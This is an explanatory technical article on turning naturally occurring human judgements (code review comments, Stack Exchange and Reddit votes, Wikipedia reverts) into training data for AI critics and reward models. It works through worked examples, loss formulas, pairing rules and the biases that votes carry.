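# Naturally occurring evaluative text as training data for AI critics

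## What counts as a verdict in ordinary text, and how can it train a critic?

People judge each other's work in writing when they vote on forum answers, comment on code changes, grade essays or tag Wikipedia articles that lack citations. This is naturally occurring evaluative text, which people produce for their own purposes rather than as training data. AI developers collect it to train critics, which are models that judge a piece of work by scoring it, choosing the better of two items or writing out what is wrong with it. Critics supply the reward signal for training other models and help people check work that is hard to check unaided. A verdict is any recorded human judgement of a piece of work, and mining means converting existing verdicts into training examples by rule.

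Code review, in which programmers read each other's changes before accepting them, offers a compact case. Li, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, reproduce a review of an app that sets a phone's wallpaper. One line decides whether to close a progress window:

`if (progressDialog.isShowing() && progressDialog != null)`

The reviewer wrote: "flip the conditions, null check should be done before". The program evaluates the conditions from left to right, so it asks whether the window is showing before it has checked that a window exists. If there is none, the program crashes. The corrected line swaps the two:

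`if (progressDialog != null && progressDialog.isShowing())`

This one exchange yields at least five training examples.

| Input | Target | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Original line | "Needs a comment" | Spotting suspect work |
| Original line | The reviewer's comment | Writing criticism |
| Original line and comment | Corrected line | Acting on criticism |
| Original line | Corrected line | Repairing unprompted |
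| Both lines | "The corrected line is better" | Choosing between versions |

Li and colleagues trained on examples of the first three kinds. *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation* (2022) adds unprompted repair, and *Towards Automating Code Review Activities* (2021) had already built a dataset for this by deleting the comment from each of 17,194 triplets of code, comment and revision. The last row is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) builds such pairs by treating a human correction of a machine translation as preferred over the original. Before training, its translation model gave the corrected text the higher probability only 57.8% of the time for English to German, so it still had much to learn from the pairs.

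Nobody in the wallpaper review recorded that the comment caused the correction. Li and colleagues assume a comment helped cause a later change in the same review if that change alters the lines under discussion, and they discard cases where several comments or revisions are hard to separate. Every mined dataset relies on a similar assumption.

### The forms a verdict takes

The simplest verdict is a number, such as a vote count or a grade. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) paired comments under the same Reddit post and labelled the one with more upvotes "better"; *WorldPM* (2025) did much the same with net votes from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. Numbers are plentiful and easy to rank, but they come without reasons. Turning them into pairs also discards the margin, so 41 votes against 40 gets the same label as 4,000 against 2 unless the dataset's builders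 control for it.

A category is a decision such as accept, reject or revert, or a tag that names a fault. The 2021 paper used Wikipedia edits that undo suspected vandalism, and labelled the restored text "better". Unlike a vote, a category can identify the kind of fault, but it is still coarse. An acceptance does not distinguish excellent work from barely adequate work, and a critic trained on vandalism reverts may learn little beyond how to recognise vandalism.

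Written criticism can point to a faulty passage and explain the fault, so pairing it with the work it addresses makes a critique example. But comments often depend on information outside the record. In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026), two reviewers who saw only the code change helped identify 184 pairs that could not teach a model to write useful comments from the change alone. Many criticisms also omit the remedy. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) examined critiques that OpenAI had paid annotators to write about summaries, and classed more than 47% as unconstructive, meaning that they did not explain what would be correct or how to fix the problem. Volunteers writing for colleagues who already know the context are unlikely to include the remedy more often than these annotators did.

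Criticism followed by a repair fills that gap. Li and colleagues gave the wallpaper comment to two other models. One deleted the null check and the other changed "and" to "or". Both edited the right line, but neither fixed the crash. The human repair rules out both of these readings of the comment, while the comment alone does not if a model has misunderstood it. However, a repair is only one of several acceptable answers, and an author may make it to satisfy a reviewer who was wrong.

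### Training on critiques and on pairs

Supervised fine-tuning uses written criticism directly. Developers start from a model that has already learned from general text, show it a piece of work, and adjust it to give more probability to the criticism that a person wrote. For code *c* and a comment made of words *w*, Li and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(w_t \mid c, w_{<t})$$

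Each word in the comment adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, given the code and the comment so far. A word with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and a word with probability 0.05 adds 3.0. The formula doesn't depend on whether the comment is correct, so it treats "Why do we need this?" the same way as a comment that identifies a crash. A critic trained on many such questions will learn to ask them.

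The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal. *Shepherd* (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 critique examples, and the model consistently gave better feedback than SelFee, a critic built on the same base model but trained on 178,000. The two datasets differed in more than size, so the comparison does not isolate quality, but it is evidence that volume alone is not enough. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that a fine-tuned critic was helpful more often than general-purpose models with no training in critique, though still much less helpful than human critics.

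Reward modelling works from pairs. A reward model is a critic that gives a numerical score, *r*, to a response to a prompt *x*. Since a pair records only which response is better, training adjusts the scores until the better one comes out higher:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{better}) - r(x, \text{worse})\big)$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the model scores the corrected wallpaper line at 1.2 and the original at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the difference would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. In both cases training raises the score of the corrected line and lowers that of the original, but the push is more than twice as strong when the original scores higher.

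The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score for a given prompt changes nothing, so a reward model trained this way has no fixed score that means "good enough", and its scores for different prompts need not be comparable. The formula also makes the Bradley–Terry assumption that a single number per item explains all the preferences between items. This rules out people on the whole preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) uses a more flexible critic that takes both responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better. Such a critic can become biased towards the response that comes first, so the training procedure shuffles their order.

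Developers can combine the two methods. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a project on models that handle images and video, trains one reward model to write a critique and then give a score based on it. The written critique is worth keeping because a critic that picks between two responses at random is right half the time, so a correct choice is weak evidence of sound reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) therefore explores checking a model's critique against the points a human critic raised, beginning with 49 hand-labelled cases from HelpSteer3, a commissioned dataset. Review comments can be used for this kind of check, but mined votes cannot.

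### Why developers want mined verdicts

Language models are pretrained on an enormous amount of text, but most of it is finished work without the criticism that shaped it. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) classified more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl, the public web archive used to build most training corpora. Homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of the documents, and conversational text was sparse.

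There appears to be no published measurement of how much of a pretraining corpus is critique. The nearest figures are for page formats. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens (word fragments) into 24 formats. Comment sections made up 8.3%, user reviews 1.9% and question-and-answer forums 0.8%, for a total of 11.0%. This total is a poor estimate of the share of critique, because most comments do not assess anyone's work and the total leaves out plenty of criticism in blogs and academic papers.

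Developers usually keep only the pages that an automatic quality filter ranks highly. In the same data, the three formats fall to 5.8% of the text selected by one popular filter, FineWeb-Edu, and rise to 16.2% of the text selected by another, DCLM-fasttext. Developers choose a filter for other reasons, but their choice can change a model's exposure to evaluative pages almost threefold.

Mathematical text has a similar gap. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, searched 200,000 documents from two mathematics corpora for passages where a writer checks a result or abandons a failing approach, and found few. They then trained a small Llama model on documents rich in such behaviour, followed by reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. Llama had previously reached about 30% to a Qwen model's 60%. With the extra training it caught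 up, while a control version trained on documents without the behaviour improved little. The experiment supports mining ordinary text only indirectly, because it tested puzzle-solving and another model had rewritten the documents first. It does suggest that a small amount of such text (8.3 million tokens here) can help.

The alternative is to pay for verdicts. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a commissioned preference pair costs 1.30 to 1.55 dollars. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates 0.10 to 0.70 dollars for each of its own pairs, which took 10 seconds to 5 minutes each in a project lasting about nine months. Written feedback takes longer and may still be brief. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), annotators spent a median of 82 seconds on each story and wrote an average of 56.5 characters, about one short sentence. Li and colleagues gathered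 about 2.5 million code changes with comments. Commissioning that many verdicts at 1.30 dollars each would cost more than 3 million dollars, and that rate is for a choice between two responses, not for expert criticism.

Price alone is no longer enough reason to choose mining, since Banerjee and colleagues could generate and label a pair by machine for one or two cents. Most of the benefit of their machine-made data came from the first few hundred dollars' worth, after which it levelled off, which they attribute to the limits of the models that produced the data. Mined verdicts might add human judgement that those models lack, at close to the same price, but whether they do depends on the errors they contain.

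### Noise, bias and selection

Label noise consists of errors that vary from case to case, such as a misclick or a tired grader's slip. With enough data, it tends to average out. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with eight points in two classes, where each label has a 25% chance of being wrong. With eight training samples, the best-fitting classifier fits the wrong labels too, and gets only about 75% of the true classes right. With 32, it can't fit all the contradictory labels, so it matches only 75% of its training data but gets every true class right.

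Their proof needs two conditions. The correct label must remain more likely than any wrong one, and the chance of an error must depend only on the true class, not on the particular item. Systematic bias breaks the second condition. If voters favour jokes, the errors cluster on funny answers, and with more data the critic only learns that preference more precisely. Banerjee and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained assistants on pairs mined from Reddit scores. In all three model families, the trained assistants did worse than the untrained baseline. They point to visibility, humour and community norms as influences on the scores, and neither restricting the topics nor filtering by score made the Reddit pairs as effective as HelpSteer3. Part of the decline may have come from assistants picking up the style of forum comments, which would not be a problem for a critic.

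The critic's earlier training can also introduce bias. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) notes that popular items appear more often on the web, so a model trained on web text may predict an item's popularity by recognizing it from training. The model would then appear to judge writing well without having assessed its quality.

Selection means that only some work gets judged. To train a model to spot suspect code, Li and colleagues labelled every change with a comment as suspect and every change without one as correct. But a flawed change may have no comment because the reviewer was busy or missed the flaw. Suppose that 15 of 100 uncommented changes contain a bug nobody mentioned. A critic that catches all 15 is penalized for 15 false alarms, so it learns to flag fewer bugs.

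Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled examples, and *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) shows that label noise confined to one class amounts to the same problem. In its analysis, the best possible classifier for the contaminated data ranks items in the same order as the best one for clean data, and only the cut-off between "suspect" and "fine" changes. This holds if the overlooked flaws resemble the ones reviewers caught. But reviewers probably miss subtle flaws more often than obvious ones, which would make the ranking less accurate too.

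Errors in the labels also distort the measurement of a finished critic. Take a judge that is right 90% of the time, and test it on two-way choices where 20% of the labels have been flipped at random. It scores a point when judge and label are both right, and again when both are wrong:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

If 20% of the labels were flipped at random, a perfect judge would score 80%. Each point of true accuracy would move the score by only 0.6 of a point, so two critics whose true accuracy differs by five points would score three points apart. A score of 85% on a large test of this kind would be a warning. No judge can predict random flips, so the label errors must follow a pattern that the critic has learned.

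The true error rate is rarely known, but agreement between people gives a rough estimate. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee and colleagues report that two of them each judged the same 50 pairs of responses for helpfulness and 50 for summarisation, and agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs and 60% of the summarisation pairs. If every pair has a right answer and the two people err independently and equally often, each is wrong about 11% of the time on helpfulness and 28% on summarisation. Any critic tested against one person's labels could then score at most about 89% and 72%. These estimates are imprecise because each task had only 50 pairs. They also miss errors that the two people share. If both favour longer answers, they will agree with each other, and a critic that has learned the same preference will agree with them.

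## How are forum votes and comments turned into training data?

A question on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, or on one of Reddit's discussion boards (subreddits) often draws several answers, and readers vote each one up or down. One thread can supply many preference pairs, but answers posted hours earlier have more time to collect votes, and a lead of a few votes may mean nothing. Developers therefore use rules to decide which pairs to keep, and these rules differ so much that the same five answers can yield two pairs or ten.

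### Pairing the answers in one thread

The first step is choosing threads. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP, 2023) covers 18 subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers, such as r/askculinary and r/legaladvice. These were selected as places where posts ask a question, readers value answers for their helpfulness, and answers rest on more than personal experience. SHP then pairs answers to the same question, because scores on different questions partly reflect how busy each thread was.

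Suppose a home baker asks at 9:00 why a loaf collapses as it cools, and five people answer.

| Answer | Posted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9:10 | 60 |
| B | 9:45 | 24 |
| C | 11:00 | 100 |
| D | 13:00 | 28 |
| E | 20:00 | 6 |

Five answers make ten pairs, and a developer who looked only at the scores could label all ten. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, use stricter rules. They mined votes on short stories from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where several people write a story for the same prompt. Both stories in a pair need at least 10 upvotes, which in the bread thread would rule out E and the four pairs it belongs to. The gap must be at least 25% of the higher score, and the higher-scoring story must also be the later one. Six pairs are left to check:

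| Pair | Gap | Is the winner later? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | 40% | Yes | Keep |
| C over B | 76% | Yes | Keep |
| D over B | 14% | Yes | Drop |
| A over B | 60% | No | Drop |
| A over D | 53% | No | Drop |
| C over D | 72% | No | Drop |

The time rule comes from the Stanford dataset, which also requires a minimum score of only 2 but no minimum gap, so it would keep D over B as well. The rule accounts for early comments collecting votes simply because more people see them. A head start could explain an early answer's lead, but not the lead of a later answer that overtakes it.

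However, the rule discards potentially useful pairs, such as A and D, where A won by 60 to 28 and may well be the better answer. The rule also makes the winner the later answer in every pair, so a critic could learn to reward signs that an answer was posted later, such as "as others have said".

The Stanford dataset also excludes edited posts, adult content, and comments by moderators or by the person who asked. It takes at most 50 comments from each post, but 50 comments can form 1,225 pairs, so its builders suggest training on only a few pairs per post. In Fein and colleagues' data, the longer story won 65.25% of the time, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, which requires discarding at least 30 of every 100 pairs.

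### Preference model pretraining

Developers used votes on a large scale before they had these safeguards. In 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, from the AI company Anthropic, introduced preference model pretraining. Commissioned preference datasets usually had only thousands or tens of thousands of pairs, so the researchers added a stage between training a language model on general text and training it on commissioned pairs. In this stage, the model learned from 5.8 million pairs mined from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from reverted vandalism on Wikipedia.

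For Stack Exchange, the researchers converted an answer's upvotes *u* into a score:

$$s = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1+u)\big) + a$$

Here *a* is 1 if the asker accepted the answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer with a negative vote total scored −1. Two answers could form a pair only if their scores differed. If the numbers in the bread thread are upvotes, A scores 6, B 5, C 7, D 5 and E 3. B and D tie, which leaves nine eligible pairs. The earlier answer scores higher in seven of them, possibly because it had more time to collect votes. Because the score is logarithmic, the extra point for acceptance adds about as much as doubling the votes. If the baker accepts D, its score rises to 6, above B's and equal to A's. *WorldPM*, a later project by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, counts acceptance as one extra vote, which would raise D only from 28 votes to 29.

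The Anthropic researchers then made the task cruder, and it worked better. They replaced each comparison of a better answer A with a worse answer B by two simpler ones:

`GOOD: A` ranks above `BAD: A`

`BAD: B` ranks above `GOOD: B`

The model now only has to attach the right tag to each of A and B, instead of ranking them against each other. Across the later tasks, this version beat ordinary ranked pairs by an average of about 5 percentage points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and 2 points after 5,000.

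One proposed explanation is that learning a detailed ranking from a forum makes it harder to learn a later task that ranks things differently. To test this, researchers trained models on 676 two-letter symbols in an arbitrary order. The models first learned a scrambled version of the order and then the true one. The more scrambled the first version was, the more examples the models needed to learn the true order, and beyond a certain point they did worse than models with no pretraining. Learning only which symbols belonged in the top half was about as useful as learning a moderately scrambled order. These results support the explanation, although real preferences don't form a single ranked list.

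Training on the mined pairs transferred to tasks very different from forum threads: comparing summaries, choosing sensible endings to everyday scenes, and judging ethical questions. With 500 pairs for fine-tuning, pretraining on the mixture of all three sources helped models above roughly a billion parameters but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models benefited less, as one would expect if mined judgments mostly make up for a shortage of commissioned ones.

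Training on the preference loss alone transferred poorly. It helped when there were few fine-tuning examples, but with more of them the model did worse than one that had skipped the forum stage. The researchers fixed this by also training the model to predict the text of the better answer word by word. Training on the text alone gave almost no benefit, so the gain came from the combination. The researchers suspect that a model trained only on the preference loss learns shallow cues such as length, and that predicting the text forces it to keep more substantial features.

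### Cleaner pairs or more of them?

The Stanford dataset, with its time rule, contains 385,563 pairs. A model with about 3 billion parameters, trained on all of them, predicted the preferred comment 72–73% of the time on unseen posts, with results between 65% and 80% on individual subreddits. The dataset's builders warn that a critic trained on one subject, such as cooking, does poorly on an unrelated one, such as cars. They also trained a model only on pairs where one comment had at least twice the other's score, with no more than five pairs per post. On cooking questions, it was more accurate on most test pairs than a model trained on everything, though the limit on pairs per post may explain some of the improvement. A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds data from Stack Exchange and contains between 1 and 10 million examples.

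*WorldPM* took the opposite approach, with few rules and about 15 million pairs. It describes no control for posting time. Its researchers trained separate models on pairs 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and 11 or more votes apart, and found no consistent advantage for large gaps. The model trained on the narrowest gaps scored 79.9% on one benchmark, against 84–86% for the others, but came first on another. The two projects' results may still be compatible, because the Stanford team tested its critics on votes from the same forum, where a wide gap gives a cleaner label. *WorldPM* tested its critics on chatbot responses, where much of what separates two forum answers may not matter.

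The choice of forum mattered much more. *WorldPM* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each source. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score about 50. The first test uses chatbot users' votes, and the second uses questions with known answers. The other three are general benchmarks for reward models.

| Training source | Chatbot users' votes | Known answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
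|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Its mathematics site only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |

Reddit data did poorly here, as Reddit pairs did for Banerjee and colleagues. The mathematics row is more surprising, because a critic trained only on votes on mathematical answers judged general conversation about as well as one trained on all of Stack Exchange. It evidently learned something that was not specific to mathematics, perhaps a preference for answers that address the question. This seems to conflict with the Stanford team's warning about unrelated subjects, though the models and tests were different.

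### What improves with scale

Because of that comparison, *WorldPM* used only Stack Exchange for its main experiment. It trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the 15 million pairs, using each pair once, and tracked the loss on three kinds of test during training.

| Kind of test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors, off-topic or incomplete answers | Improves | Improves | Improves |
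| Picking the correct answer in code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following | No gain | Slight gain on two tests of six, worse on some harder ones | Improves on all six |
| Matching people's or GPT-4's preferences | No gain | No gain | No gain |

In the first row, the loss fell along a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data cut it by a similar proportion. The second row shows that a large model can learn something from the same votes that a small one can't. The researchers don't know exactly what it learns, but they report that the 72-billion-parameter model's loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. They think the model had found a better way to represent preferences. This interpretation is speculative because it rests on one event in one training run.

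The third row is a problem for anyone who wants to use votes to teach critics taste. The researchers suspect that style is the main cause. Early in training, their critics relied on length. They were right on 82% of validation pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% where the shorter one had. With more data, the first figure held steady while the second rose, so the critics became less dependent on length. However, some of the preference tests rewarded length, so critics that relied on it less scored lower on them. Statistically removing the effect of length and formatting revealed an advantage for the 72-billion-parameter model over the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests. It didn't reveal any improvement from more data, and the researchers don't explain why.

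They also note that developers now have other ways to check mathematics and code, such as fixed rules, and need reward models most in subjective areas. Votes therefore scaled best in the areas where developers have the most alternatives to critics. Even so, training on forum data first could improve a model that was later fine-tuned on commissioned data. After fine-tuning on about 7,000 commissioned pairs from HelpSteer2, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 69.3% on a test of judging code, against 60.8% without the forum stage. With a fine-tuning set of 800,000 pairs, it scored 73.5% with the forum stage and 72.2% without it, and the forum stage made the result on a mathematics test slightly worse. As in the Anthropic study, forum votes helped most when other labels were scarce.

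The last test was whether a better critic produces a better assistant. The Qwen team trained a 32-billion-parameter assistant with each of two reward models, one with forum pretraining and one without. On the company's own tests, the version with forum pretraining gained from 1.1 points on open questions to 7.9 points on code, with a gain of 4.6 points on creative writing. The writing result suggests that votes can help in a subjective area once a developer has fine-tuned the critic on other preferences. However, these tests appear to rely on an AI judge, so the scores may reflect that judge's preferences.

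### Can another critic clean the votes?

One way to handle errors in the votes is to discard pairs where an existing reward model disagrees with the crowd. *WorldPM* reports that this filtering raised the RewardBench score of a critic trained on Quora from 69.0% to 85.4%, but raised the score of one trained on Stack Exchange only from 84.4% to 84.9%. The paper attributes the difference to Stack Exchange's stricter moderation.

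They also trained critics on the discarded pairs, using the crowd's labels. These critics scored far below chance, with between 16% and 20% on RewardBench and about 36% on questions with known answers. They had learned a consistent preference opposite to the usual one. The researchers concluded that filtering imposes the reward model's preferences on the data, and that developers should treat apparent contradictions in the votes as real human preferences.

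The experiment doesn't settle whether the votes that contradict the critic come from carelessness or legitimate taste. In either case, training on pairs chosen because they contradict a good critic will tend to produce a critic with the opposite preferences. The result on known answers does count against keeping every vote, since a preference that leads a critic to the wrong answer about two times in three is hard to defend as taste. But the researchers are right that a filtered vote is no longer purely a human verdict. A developer who mines forums for judgement that existing models lack will lose some of it by filtering.

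### What the pairing rules gain

Fein and colleagues tested their filtering rules by training the same 1-billion-parameter critic on three versions of the story votes. The first version required a minimum vote count and gap but had no time rule. It had 395,000 pairs, and the critic's accuracy levelled off at 65%. The second used the time rule and a gap, but no length balancing or minimum vote count. It had 1.03 million pairs, and accuracy reached 70%, but the critic chose the longer story in most cases. The third applied all the filters and had only 43,827 pairs, yet it produced a more accurate critic than either of the others.

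The test pairs were filtered by the same rules as the filtered training set, which gave a critic trained on that set some advantage. For example, the later story wins in every test pair, which penalises a critic that has learned the votes' bias towards early stories. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of each rule, because the versions differ in more than one way. It is still good evidence that more data alone can't make up for carelessly pairing stories by their Reddit votes.

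The best critic trained on the filtered data, an 8-billion-parameter model, agreed with the votes on 78% of 2,480 newer story pairs. Without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, agreed on 73%, and small open models on 56–60%. These models date from early 2025, so the critic's lead over current ones may be smaller. Training a critic to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered accuracy to 72%, even though it learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Perhaps a written argument for one story captures little of why readers liked it.

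Judging stories that no forum has seen is harder, but such a critic can do it to some extent. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the critic to pick the best and worst. Online workers preferred the critic's top pick 57% of the time and its bottom pick 41%, while choices made by Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The 57% is a modest success, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart.

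### Matching comments to answers

Votes don't include reasons, but forums also contain written criticism in the replies to answers. *Shepherd*, a 2023 critic from Meta, used data from Stack Exchange and 16 subreddits, such as r/AskHistorians and r/AskDocs. Meta treated each post as a question, each top-level comment as an answer and each reply to that comment as a possible critique.

Most replies are jokes, thanks or new questions rather than critiques, and many answers have no suitable critique at all. The builders wanted replies that either improve a mostly correct answer or point out an error in a wrong one. They searched for keywords: "agree", "indeed" or "you're right" for the first kind, and "wrong", "incorrect" or "beg to differ" for the second. Keywords miss many critiques. For example, the code reviewer's remark about the wallpaper app, "flip the conditions, null check should be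 done before", contains none of these words. The builders also collected replies that came before an edit to the answer, which could catch comments like that one. This assumes, as with the code review data, that the comment helped cause the change.

A confident reply may be mistaken, so the builders used votes as a check. For an improvement, the vote threshold was 10 for the answer and 2 for the reply. For a correction, the reply had to score above 2 and outscore the answer. Suppose answer B in the bread thread has 24 votes, and someone replies, "This is wrong, the loaf needs longer in the oven." The reply becomes a training example if it has 31 votes but not if it has 12, even if it is right. The rule protects against bad corrections but excludes many good ones, especially those posted after most readers have left.

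The builders then kept only the highest-scoring critique from each post and removed profanity, replies containing links or images, and replies that addressed the question instead of the answer. They don't report how many candidates they began with, so the fraction they kept is unknown. About 6,700 of the roughly 8,000 training examples came from the forums, and paid experts wrote the other 1,317. By comparison, Anthropic extracted 5.8 million vote pairs from Stack Exchange alone. The two projects filtered very differently, but usable written criticism is clearly much scarcer than usable votes.

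Using forum data didn't save Meta much money. A vendor quoted 8 dollars for each expert example, so 6,700 more would have cost about 54,000 dollars. But Meta found the community feedback more informative and diverse than the experts', though less formal. One example kept in the data begins "You are obviously wrong" and ends by asking someone to kill Internet Explorer.

*Shepherd* tested its critic on 352 questions with answers. Human judges and GPT-4 each compared its critiques with those of three other models.

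| Shepherd against | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 72.4% | 87.0% |
| SelFee | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 49.6% | 56.0% |

On average, Shepherd drew with ChatGPT, which was a strong result for a 7-billion-parameter model in 2023, but its results varied widely between test sets. Human judges favoured Shepherd 66.3% of the time on 52 recent Reddit questions, but only 38.0% on a set of general instructions. Shepherd's developers chose recent questions so that no model could have seen them in training, which may explain the difference. But Shepherd had also learned from Reddit, and may just have been better at Reddit-style criticism.

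In the scores for individual critiques, Shepherd earned the top mark, given to critiques that were both correct and very useful, more often than ChatGPT, but it also misjudged more answers. For example, one answer stated that frogs eat insects and other small invertebrates, and that some species also eat fruit. ChatGPT and Alpaca approved it, but Shepherd's critique called it inaccurate and claimed that some frogs live mainly on plants. The keyword filter may have contributed to such errors, because it selects comments by people who are sure that someone is wrong.

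Shepherd compares versions of its critic that were all trained on the full forum data and differed only in the amount of expert data. Performance rose as the expert data increased from about 100 examples to 1,300, so the experts' contribution was valuable even though it made up only a sixth of the final set. Because every version included the forum data, the comparison doesn't show how good a critic trained only on forum comments would be.

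### Votes alongside other labels

Developers have used votes alone, as in *LitBench*; as a foundation for commissioned data, as in *WorldPM*; and mixed with other labels, as in *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *EnGRICH* uses a training set of 60,000 preference pairs. Of these, 12,000 come with human critiques, all from the commissioned dataset HelpSteer3. The other 48,000 have only a label for the better response and come from several sources, including the story votes from *LitBench*.

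The idea is to spread what the human critiques teach to pairs that have none. A helper model learns from the critiques to list the points that a good assessment of a given pair should cover. A second helper checks the critic's written assessment against the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect points, the assessment scores

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

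An assessment that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or about 0.67. Errors lower the score more than omissions do. Three matches with two omissions and no errors would score 6/8, or 0.75. The critic gets this score as a bonus only if it also picks the response labelled as better. If it picks the other one, it gets nothing, however good its reasoning is.

For a pair of stories, the votes determine which assessments can earn a reward, and the list of points determines how much. On pairs without human critiques, the votes also affect how the first helper learns to write these lists, because it earns more when its list gives higher scores to assessments that chose the story voters favoured. This lets Li and colleagues get more from a vote than a choice between A and B. But if voters favoured a story for its length or its jokes, the helper can be rewarded for listing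 points that justify that choice.

With base models of both 4 and 12 billion parameters, the resulting critics beat those trained with comparable methods on all seven benchmarks, including *LitBench*. The story votes were only one part of the training mixture, so the gain can't be credited to them.

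## What do votes measure besides quality?

A forum answer's position on the page, its current score and its author's name may all influence how readers vote on it. A reward model trained on those votes usually takes only the text as input, so these influences affect it only through the votes. If they favour answers at random, they just add label noise. But if they favour answers that share a trait, such as brevity or a confident tone, the model learns to reward that trait.

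Suppose quick and considered answers are equally good, but the quick ones win 70% of pairs because they had a head start. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when σ(*d*) = 0.7, where *d* is the difference in scores:

$$d = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The critic will score quick answers about 0.85 higher. If the head starts had been random, each kind of answer would have won half the time and *d* would be 0. Random influences still make the critic underestimate real differences. If they flip 20% of the labels, answers that deserve to win 80% of the time win only 68%, and the learned difference shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75.

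### Votes already shown

Reddit displays scores and uses them to rank posts and comments. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) cast votes at random to measure the effect of a single early vote. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked the newest post every two minutes and, after a delay of up to an hour, gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. A second program did the same with new comments on posts that were gaining popularity. Four days later, the researchers recorded each final score and subtracted their own vote.

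The experiment covered 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. (The paper's introduction gives 128,316 comments, which matches the total if the downvoted ones are counted twice.) The table shows the change in average final score compared with posts and comments that received no random vote.

| | Random upvote | Random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Comments | No significant change | −37.4% |

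The posts that received a vote were chosen at random, so differences in quality can't explain the results for posts. Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain from an upvote mainly to visibility, because an upvote raises a post in the ranking, more people then see it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. A downvote may do more harm to comments because Reddit shows only the top 200 by default, and losing one point can push a comment out of view.

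The comment results are less certain. Each treatment was supposed to be equally likely, but the groups contain 35,704 upvoted, 31,830 downvoted and 28,952 untouched comments, a far more uneven split than chance would produce. If the program lost more records from some groups than from others, the averages could be misleading. Tests comparing the whole distribution of scores did find a difference, so upvotes may also have had an effect that doesn't show in the average.

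Most comments never received any votes, so the effect came mainly from the few that became popular, which are the ones mined datasets keep. Suppose two stories posted as Reddit comments would each have reached 30 points, but a stray downvote lowers one story's final score by the average 37.4%, to about 19. The gap passes the 25% rule in *LitBench*, and if the higher-scoring story is also the later one, the pair enters the dataset with a label determined by one random vote. A minimum gap filters out close results, but not wide gaps caused by chance.

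Outside an experiment, the first vote reflects an early reader's reaction to the text. Herding then magnifies that reader's taste, which could favour answers that make a good impression at a glance.

### Position on the page

Stack Exchange lists the highest-scoring answers first by default. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) used records of 23 million votes from 250 of its communities to find what best predicts which answer a voter will choose. Of a dozen attributes, the strongest predictors were an answer's place on the page and its share of the total words in all the answers to that question. Both became stronger predictors as the number of answers rose from 2 to 20. This may be because voters use shortcuts when there is too much to read, or because people who vote late are less careful.

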